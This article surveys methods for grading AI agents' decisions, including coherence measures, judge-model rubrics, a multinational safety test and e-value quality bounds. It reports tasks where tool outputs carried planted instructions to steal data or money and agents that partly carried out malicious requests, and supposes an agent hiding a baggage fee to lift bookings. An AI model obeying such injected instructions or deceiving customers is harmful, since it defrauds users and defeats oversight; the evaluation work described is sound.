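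In the runs without memory of earlier hands, the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 from the correct ones. An agent that never updated its starting belief would have done better. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on actions that fitted their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random play. In cases where a model's actions mostly responded to its situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was four points below chance.

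In ten of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the computed strategy varied with the situation, the model took the same action every time. Some of this rigidity came from the sampling settings. Of the 46 combinations that allowed a test, 16 showed completely constant play when the models always chose their most likely reply, but only five did when the models chose with a little randomness.

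The equilibrium is also a questionable standard against a weak opponent. One of the four opponents always bets, so its bet gives no information about its card, and the true chance of a king is 50%. A model that correctly answered 50% would be given an error of 0.25. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the request for a belief described an opponent who can't be exploited, while the request for an action didn't. This difference in wording may explain part of the mismatch between beliefs and actions.

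The models are small, and none is a reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence about the agents companies deploy now. Separating belief from action is more widely useful. The airline could ask its agent, in a separate request, how likely a passenger is to miss the Athens connection. If the agent estimates 30% and books the connection anyway, its estimate is wrong and its choice contradicts the estimate, since 30% of £400 is £120. The booking happens to be right, but the airline shouldn't count on that next time.

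### Checking choices against each other

Nobody can compute the optimum for most real work. Helzner's alternative is to check whether an agent's choices are coherent, meaning they fit together as if the agent were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The method doesn't need an answer key or a record of outcomes.

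Nobody is perfectly coherent, so Helzner measures the degree. If $V(r)$ is the expected utility of option $r$, the model assumes that the agent chooses it with probability

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha V(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha V(j)}} ,$$

where the sum covers all the options and $\alpha$ is the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. On a scale where losing £400 has a utility of 0 and losing nothing has a utility of 1, the connection to Athens is worth 0.90 and the direct flight 0.85. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ picks the connection half the time, as if by tossing a coin. With $\alpha = 20$ it does so 73% of the time, and with $\alpha = 100$, 99% of the time.

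Helzner tried the method on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, it chose between gambles that paid up to $3, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. A sound measure of coherence should probably fall as the temperature rises.

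Raising the temperature lowered GPT-4o's estimated $\alpha$ in both tasks. On the gambles, it fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. The results for Claude were inconclusive in both tasks. Helzner calculates that the insurance test could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall in that task was about 25. The test would therefore probably have missed an effect of the same size in Claude, so the two models may not differ in how they respond to temperature. Helzner warns against using $\alpha$ to rank models by rationality. The experiment is best seen as a check that $\alpha$ responds to added noise.

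Coherence is also a weak guarantee of good decisions. Helzner deliberately keeps $\alpha$ separate from what the agent believes and what it wants. An agent that cares only about the airline's commission, and so always sells the ticket that earns the most, can be perfectly coherent while serving its passengers badly. So can an agent that wrongly believes nobody ever misses a connection. In Helzner's experiment, the statistical model used 32 numbers to describe each of only 30 claims or gambles, so it could fit almost any pattern of beliefs, and mistaken beliefs need not lower the score.

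Conversely, a low $\alpha$ may mean that the agent chooses carelessly, or that it is carefully pursuing something the model leaves out. Because $\alpha$ describes hundreds of choices together, the airline can't use it to judge whether any single booking was a good one.

### Counting faults step by step

Evaluators can also look for steps that are hard to defend under any reasonable aim, such as asking a question the customer has already answered. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act as family doctors, using 2,428 cases based on real consultations. An agent can question a simulated patient, examine them, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer them to a specialist.

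Chen and colleagues counted repeated questions, examinations and tests. They didn't compare each consultation with an expert's, because doctors can reasonably gather evidence in different orders. The table shows six of the ten agents for which they report these counts.

| Agent | Repeated questions per consultation | All repeated steps | Correct diagnoses | Necessary referrals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
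| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 64.1% | 51.2% |
| Huatuo-o1 (72B) | 0.34 | 0.78 | 62.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 1.80 | 2.60 | 49.1% | 68.2% |
| DoctorAgent-RL (7B) | 3.46 | 4.62 | 41.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.00 | 1.02 | 40.4% | 89.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of an agent's steps tracks the quality of its results, and for diagnosis they are right. Ranking the ten agents by all repeated steps gives nearly the same order as ranking them by correct diagnoses, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match). The number of repeated questions alone is a less reliable indicator, since Qwen2.5 (7B) repeated none and had the worst diagnoses.

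The agreement is weaker for referrals, where the correlation with repeated steps is 0.66. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely repeated itself, but it tried to treat two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist. The final decision in such a consultation is dangerous even if each step looks tidy. A repeated step also isn't always a fault, because some of the simulated patients are confused or have poor memories, and a good doctor might well ask them the same thing twice.

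In other work, process and outcome agree less. *AgentLens* scored the process of eight coding models on 47 tasks, in both successful and failed runs. The ranking by overall quality agreed only moderately with the ranking by success rate (Kendall's τ = 0.43), which means that the two rankings put about 20 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. GPT-4o passed only 34.9% of its runs but came third for quality once the researchers removed the points for success. The process score in *AgentLens* therefore adds more information than the count of repeated steps does in the clinic, although neither study shows that its score measures decision quality.

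### One name for several measures

Some studies use the term "decision quality" for something else entirely. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, applies it to advice for engineers whose login service has started failing after an update. The score is

$$DQ = 0.40\,V + 0.30\,S + 0.30\,R ,$$

where $V$ is the share of suggested actions that are technically possible, $S$ is how specific they are, and $R$ is how correct they are. A program measures specificity by searching for things like version numbers and command names. It measures correctness by counting how many words the advice shares with the recorded solution, which is to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections.

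Drammeh reports an average score of 0.403 for a single request to a model and 0.692 for a chain of three specialised requests. Every piece of advice in both conditions got full marks for validity, which contributed 0.40 to each score, so the single request got almost nothing for the other criteria. The formula can also give wrong advice a high score. The advice "do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" is the opposite of the solution, but it would score about 0.93 because it contains a version number and five of the solution's nine words. All the trials used the same incident and a very small model, and Drammeh acknowledges that the scoring program does not measure understanding.

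This score depends on the wording of the advice, not on what the adviser knew, how likely each remedy was to work, or how serious a mistake would be. A high score is therefore not evidence of decision quality in the sense used in decision analysis.

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) uses "offline decision quality" to mean how well a controller, a model that advises an agent, predicts whether a run will pass. When an agent was about to finish, a controller called Jev could recommend finishing or checking the work first. It recommended checking in 29 of 53 cases, and 23 of those 29 runs would have passed anyway. Its accuracy was therefore only 55%, while always recommending finishing would have scored 87%. But accuracy counts a needless check and an uncaught failure as equal mistakes, and six of the 29 runs had failed. If checking reliably catches a failure, and an uncaught failure is more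 than about five times as bad as a check (29/6 ≈ 4.8), then checking all 29 was better than finishing without checks.

Health researchers also lack a single definition of decision quality. *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept* compares two measures of patients' decisions and finds that they differ even on whether to measure at the time of the decision or later, once the outcome is known. It argues that legitimate alternatives exist because the concept depends on context and on what people value. An airline that sees a decision quality score of 0.69 in a report therefore needs the formula before it can use the number.

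### A separate standard for each kind of choice

Decision quality is separate from behavioural dimensions such as asking or caution. Two agents might each ask a question in 20% of conversations. If one asks when the request is unclear and the other asks at random, they have the same tendency to ask, but the quality of their decisions is very different. Agents can be compared in the same way on stopping, confirming or taking risks, and each of these behaviours needs its own standard of a good choice.

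For asking, the standard is whether the answer is worth the interruption. If $p$ is the chance that a guess would be wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c ,$$

provided that the answer would settle the matter. When Ana Ruiz requests a refund without saying which of her two Denver bookings she means, a guess has an even chance of cancelling the wrong one. If that would cost her $120, the expected loss is $60, and a question takes a few seconds. The agent shouldn't ask whether she would like her receipt in blue.

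To decide whether to stop searching, the agent has to compare the likely benefit of another search with the time it takes. If one more search has a 10% chance of saving the passenger £30, the expected saving is £3, and the agent should continue only if that is worth the wait to her. If she says "stop", the agent should obey without doing this calculation, because she has the authority to end the task. That is the right decision even if another search would have saved her money. The agent should likewise follow the airline's rules on refunds and identity checks. It shouldn't skip an identity check because fraud is rare, since that decision belongs to the airline.

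When an agent can make two kinds of error, the quality of its decisions depends on how serious each kind is. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly between treating and referring in 60.2% of cases, and Kimi K2.6 in 41.2%. Sonnet missed about 155 of 201 necessary referrals and made about 38 unnecessary ones, while Kimi missed about 81 and made about 204 unnecessary ones. Kimi missed 74 fewer necessary referrals but made 166 more unnecessary ones, so its decisions were better overall if missing a necessary referral is more than about 2.2 times as bad as making an unnecessary one. Most people would put the ratio much higher for a patient who may have cancer.

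The standard for taking risks also depends on who bears the loss. An airline that makes thousands of bookings like the one to Athens can rely on the average and save £20 on each. A student with £100 in the bank who makes the trip once might sensibly pay £60 to avoid any risk of having to find £400 in a foreign airport.

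## Grading decisions when the right answer is never observed

An evaluator can score the Athens booking because the airline's records give the odds of a missed connection, but often nobody knows the odds. Suppose the airline lets an agent edit its live booking page. The agent moves the baggage question from the last step to the first, expecting more customers to finish their bookings. Automated tests can show that the page still works, but nobody ever directly observes whether the change raises the average completion rate. If bookings rise the next week, the increase might be due to the school holidays instead of the change.

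The airline can have a judge model read the agent's trajectory or ask a person to review the change, and either can assess how the agent made its choice. It can also measure the effect of the change by running an experiment that shows the old page to some customers and the new page to others.

### How a judge model applies a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a rule for scoring each one. Applied to the booking page, rubric grading might work like this:

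1. The evaluator writes the criteria before looking at any runs and gives each a weight. "Measured the current completion rate" might get a weight of 1, "can undo the change" 2, and "reported possible side effects" 1.
2. The judge model receives the task, a description of the environment, the trajectory and the rubric.
3. It gives each criterion 0 if the agent did not meet it, 1 if the agent partly met it and 2 if the agent fully met it.
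4. A program multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and divides by the maximum. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give $(2 + 2 + 2)/8 = 0.75$.
5. People score a sample of the trajectories with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores, and the evaluator compares the two.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, uses this 0–2 scale. Three psychologists scored 100 trajectories, and the judge's scores matched theirs exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 criteria. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave 2 where the psychologists gave 1. One such error in the booking-page example would raise the agent's total from 0.75 to 1.

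Automated judges agree closely with people when the criteria are concrete. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.89. *ClawTrack* (2026) has judges and people score each aspect of an agent's work separately, so that a good impression of one doesn't raise the scores for the others. Its judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.85 against 0.87).

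Judges do worse when a verdict depends on a whole run or on the quality of a plan. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed strongly with people on checks such as which files a coding agent had read, but did poorly at deciding whether it had followed its instructions, which required combining many actions across long logs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks. Judges' agreement with people (kappa) was 0.75 and 0.86 for two measures of the final output, but only 0.48 for whether the agent had a sound plan for checking its explanation. People also agreed less with each other about the plan. Of these criteria, the soundness of a plan is the closest to decision quality.

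Judges that compare two trajectories have further biases. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for options in a particular position, a preference for longer text, and inconsistent verdicts. With agents, a judge may also prefer the trajectory with more steps, even if the extra ones add nothing, or overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *BabelJudge* tests for these faults by damaging a copy of a reference trajectory, so that the tester knows which version is better. The airline could do the same by adding pointless searches to a copy of a good booking run and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version.

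### Why an accurate judge can report the wrong rate

Even a judge that is right 95% of the time can badly misstate how often something happens. Let $\theta$ be the true share of runs with a fault, $q_1$ the share of faulty runs that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the share of sound runs that it clears (its specificity). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the judge will on average flag a share

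$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) .$$

Suppose the airline's agent cancels without confirmation in 2% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of those runs and clears 95% of the others. The judge will report a rate of $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%$, more than three times the true figure, although it labels 94.9% of runs correctly. Most of its flags are false alarms because runs without the fault far outnumber runs with it. Adding more runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

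If the evaluator knows the judge's two error rates, the formula can be reversed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corrected estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share the judge flagged. Here that is $(0.067 + 0.95 - 1)/0.85 = 2\%$. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of runs with known labels. For rare faults the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those estimates. If the calibration set put the specificity at 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%, and at 96% it would be 3.1%.

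People can label unconfirmed cancellations by reading the conversations carefully, but they cannot label the booking-page change that way because its true effect is unknown. If the airline used reviewers' opinions as the labels, the corrected figure would estimate how often reviewers approve of the agent's changes, not how often the changes work.

### A joint test by government institutes

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons between judge models and people. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada took part, and published the results in January 2026. They gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but either a tool returned planted instructions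 to steal data or money, or the request was unclear or risky enough to need extra care. Two judge models and human annotators decided whether the agent had passed.

One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, though both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not completed the request.

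Some of these errors were avoidable. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious but still asked the judges to identify them. France's team wrote an alternative prompt that left out this step.

For each kind of task, Japan's team compared one judge's labels with those of its own staff. The table shows pass rates on the English tasks. The task counts and the bottom row are calculated from the published percentages.

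| Kind of task | Agent A, people | Agent A, judge | Agent B, people | Agent B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request (93) | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Harmless request, planted instructions (38) | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Harmless request that needs care (25) | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |
| All 156 tasks | 56% | 56% | 26% | 46% |

The judge and the staff disagreed on at least 30 of Agent A's tasks, even though each passed it on 88. The judge passed 15 more of the malicious requests and 15 fewer of those with planted instructions, so its errors cancelled out in the total. They did not cancel out for Agent B, whose pass rate was 20 points higher under the judge than under the staff. This reduced Agent A's lead from 30 points to 10, and on requests that needed care the judge put Agent B ahead. A single correction for the judge's error rates would not fix this comparison, because the errors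 depend on the agent and the kind of task.

Seah and colleagues don't name the judge models, but their latest references date from July 2025, so the models are probably well over a year old. The much better agreement in *iPrefBench* and *ClawTrack* may come partly from newer judges and partly from narrower questions. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, and they warn that 156 tasks are too few for firm conclusions about small differences.

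### What human reviewers can settle

The joint exercise uses human labels as the standard, but its annotators sometimes disagreed about the same trajectory. Some forced a verdict on doubtful cases, while others marked them impossible to assess. They had no agreed answer on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Adding annotators would not help if the rule itself is unclear. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions before grading starts.

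For the booking page, a reviewer can notice that the agent hid a fee, ignored customers on phones or left no way to restore the old version. People are also the right ones to decide what the airline should value, such as whether a few more bookings are worth more complaints. But a reviewer who reads the trajectory can only guess whether the change will raise completions. A longer record might not help. As Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence."

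High agreement between reviewers and a judge doesn't show that their grades are correct, because both may share a mistaken assumption. For example, both may expect customers to like an early question about baggage when customers don't.

### When a judge is good enough to use

An evaluator can set a minimum standard for a judge before using its verdicts. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, extend the τ-bench family to telephone agents in six languages. They use a judge's results only if, measured against human labels, its precision and recall both exceed 0.75, its F1 exceeds 0.80 and its kappa exceeds 0.60. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and F1 combines them in the same way as Ask-F1. Kappa is

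$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

The kappa requirement excludes judges that score well only because one answer is common. If 90% of an agent's sentences sound natural to people, a judge that labels every sentence natural has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Its kappa is 0 because it agrees with people no more often than expected by chance.

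A judge can meet all four standards and still misreport a rate. The ratio of cases it flags to actual cases equals its recall divided by its precision. A judge with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 would flag 32% too many cases, and one with those figures reversed would flag 24% too few. The standards are therefore a reasonable minimum for spotting large differences, but they don't make a reported rate exact.

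The judges of natural phrasing passed in all five languages other than English, but kappa was 0.97 in Spanish and only 0.63 in Hindi. With about 60 examples per language, two more disagreements would probably have excluded the Hindi judge. Ray and colleagues used these standards for tool use, phrasing and speech, so meeting them does not show that a judge can recognise a good decision.

### Grading a decision with several valid answers

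Some decisions have no single right answer, but a grader can still check them against data. Suppose an airline asks two agents how many spare staff it needs on Saturdays in August. One recommends twelve, and the other recommends ten with four more on call. An answer key that lists only twelve would fail the second agent, even if past absences support both plans.

*TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems like this, using real records of, for example, energy use and sales. The hardest 60 of its 240 tasks take 12 to 20 turns of conversation and end in a decision, which must include a recommendation, reasons, a level of confidence and the risks. Code checks what it can, such as whether the agent's figures match a reference calculation. GPT-5.4 then judges the decision. It is prompted to compare the decision with the actual data and the reference code's output, and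 to treat the sample decision as one valid option among several. It scores validity, quality of reasoning and completeness from 0 to 1, and the decision's grade is the average.

Averaging scores for validity, reasoning and completeness suits open decisions better than exact matching, but the average can hide a bad choice. A plan that the data contradict gets 0 for validity but still averages 0.67 if it gets full marks for reasoning and completeness, the same average as a fully valid plan with half marks for the other two. The airline should set a minimum validity score so that a good explanation can't make up for low validity.

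Kong and colleagues report that two models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7, did better on decisions than on numerical accuracy. A decision can be sound despite small errors in the figures, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern. Past records can't show how many passengers would have waited longer under the plan that wasn't used.

### Building an e-value from coin-like observations

An experiment can measure the effect of a change directly, but its results are noisy. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) proposes a way to score an agent from such results without learning which of its decisions were right. The method uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1.

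Suppose about half of the customers who reach the airline's booking page finish their booking. The airline repeatedly picks two customers at random and shows the old page to one and the new page to the other. The hypothesis is that the new page is no better. To measure evidence against it, the tester asks how much more likely each result would be if the new page had a 60% completion rate and the old one 40% than if both had 50%. If only the customer with the new page books, the ratio is

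$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1.44 .$$

| Result for one pair | Evidence that the change helped, multiply by | Evidence that it did harm, multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new-page customer books | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Only the old-page customer books | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Both book, or neither does | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If both pages really have a 50% completion rate, the average multiplier is $0.25 \times 1.44 + 0.25 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.96 = 1$, so there is no tendency for evidence to build up in favour of a useless change. Now suppose that, in five pairs, only the new-page customer books in three, only the old-page customer books in one, and both book in one. The e-value is

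$$1.44^3 \times 0.64 \times 0.96 \approx 1.83 ,$$

which is weak evidence that the change helped. Nine pairs in a row in which only the new-page customer booked would raise an e-value from 1 to about 27.

If the new page is no better, the chance that this product *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. A conventional test with a 5% error rate usually assumes that the tester fixed the number of customers in advance, so someone who checks every day and stops at the first significant result will get false positives more than 5% of the time. Early stopping matters with agents because the airline would want to end a trial as soon as a change seemed to be driving customers away.

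### From e-values to a bound on quality

Cho and colleagues define the quality of an agent's $M$ decisions as

$$\theta_* = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i \theta_i .$$

The label $\theta_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody observes it. The evaluator defines "correct", for instance as raising completed bookings by at least 10% without causing more crashes. The evaluator also chooses the weight $c_i$. With $c_i = 1/M$, quality is the share of correct decisions. The weights can depend on what happened in the run, so the airline could count only the changes that the agent decided to keep.

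The upper bound starts by giving each decision full credit and removes credit as evidence builds up against it. Let $e_{i,t}$ be the multiplier from observation $t$ for the hypothesis that decision $i$ was correct, and $\bar e_{i,t}$ the multiplier for the hypothesis that it was not. A high $e_{i,t}$ is therefore evidence against the decision and a high $\bar e_{i,t}$ is evidence for it. The evaluator chooses non-negative weights $w_{i,t}$ and $\bar w_{i,t}$ before seeing each observation and adds up

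$$A_i = \sum_t w_{i,t}(e_{i,t}-1), \qquad \bar A_i = \sum_t \bar w_{i,t}(\bar e_{i,t}-1) .$$

The estimated upper bound is the total, over all the decisions, of

$$u_i = \max(-\bar A_i,\; c_i - A_i) .$$

If a decision was correct, $A_i$ averages zero or less, so $c_i - A_i$ averages at least the full credit $c_i$. If it was wrong, $\bar A_i$ averages zero or less, so $-\bar A_i$ averages at least zero, which is the correct credit for a wrong decision. The larger of the two terms therefore averages at least the correct credit. The estimated lower bound reverses this reasoning and gives credit only as evidence accumulates that a decision was correct.

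Suppose an agent makes four changes, each worth 0.25, and the evaluator has one e-value against each: 0.2, 1, 4 and 11. With $w = 0.05$ and $\bar w = 0$, the four terms are 0.29, 0.25, 0.10 and 0, so the estimated upper bound on the share of correct changes is 64%. The last change gets no credit because the evidence against it is strong.

This bound holds on average over many repetitions of the whole process. In any one run, the estimate can fall below the true share. Cho and colleagues therefore also construct 90% confidence sets, which contain the true quality in at least 90% of repetitions. For these, they consider every way of labelling the decisions right or wrong, and calculate

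$$K = 1 + \sum_i \left(\theta_i A_i + (1-\theta_i)\bar A_i\right)$$

for each labelling. With stricter limits on the weights, $K$ is itself an e-value against that labelling. They reject the labelling if $K$ reaches 10, and the confidence set contains the quality scores of all the labellings that remain.

The weights must be the same for every labelling, because agents react to their own results. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a good change, and a false alarm sometimes leads it to add a harmful fix. A nominal 90% confidence set then misses the true quality 14.5% of the time if the evaluator chooses separate weights for each labelling, compared with 4.5% if the weights are shared.

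### Two agents speeding up NetworkX

Cho and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked alone on NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and could propose up to 50 small changes to make it faster. The agents had to run the library's tests after each edit, and every session started from the code that earlier sessions had left.

After both agents had finished, the researchers timed each change against the version just before it. They ran both versions on the same randomly generated network, which the agent had never seen, and checked that the outputs matched. They checked the e-values after ten comparisons and then after every five more. They stopped when the e-value for or against the change reached 100, or after 150 comparisons.

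A change counted as correct if it cut the typical running time by at least 5%. The estimated share of correct changes was at least about 0.15 for Opus and at most 0.11 for Haiku. If each agent made 50 changes, at least seven or eight of Opus's would be correct, compared with at most five or six of Haiku's. The gap persisted when the researchers required larger speed-ups.

These bounds hold on average, so the gap between them doesn't give 90% confidence that Opus is better. The 90% confidence sets support the weaker conclusion that each agent made some changes that cut running time by 10% or more. Each set also covers only one agent and one threshold.

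The experiment followed only one sequence of changes per model, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between attempts. Cho and colleagues call it a case study, not a rigorous evaluation. The e-values are exact only if the logarithms of the timing ratios follow a normal distribution, and approximate otherwise. The score also doesn't depend on the size of a success. A change that halves the running time counts the same as one that cuts it by 6%, and an agent that splits one large improvement into two smaller ones can get credit twice.

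The method removes luck from the measurement, but the agent can still get a choice right by luck. A change it made for a bad reason counts as correct if it happens to work, so the airline would also need the trajectory to judge how well the agent used what it knew.

### What an experiment cannot reach

The formula for quality counts only decisions the agent made. Suppose the booking page has a payment form that fails on older phones, but the agent's 50 changes are all to button colours and the order of questions. If 40 of them help a little, its score is 80%, although it missed the one repair that would have helped most. A reviewer who knows the page could point out the missed repair, and the airline could compare the total gain in bookings with the gain another agent or a human team achieved from the same starting point.

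An experiment also shows only the effects that somebody measures. If the agent raises bookings by making the baggage fee harder to notice, the change will count as correct, even though complaints may arrive months later. Including complaints in the definition of a correct change would help only if the trial ran long enough to record them. A judge model or a reviewer might notice the hidden fee on the first day.

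The hardest cases are actions that nobody can undo or repeat. The airline can show a new page to thousands of customers, but it can delete its only copy of a database just once, so it can't measure how often that turns out well. With the multipliers used for the booking page, a single observation can raise an e-value only from 1 to 1.44. The airline could rehearse the deletion on a test copy, but that won't reveal whether another department still relies on the original. For such actions, it has to rely mainly on the judgement of a reviewer, perhaps helped by a judge model, before the agent acts.
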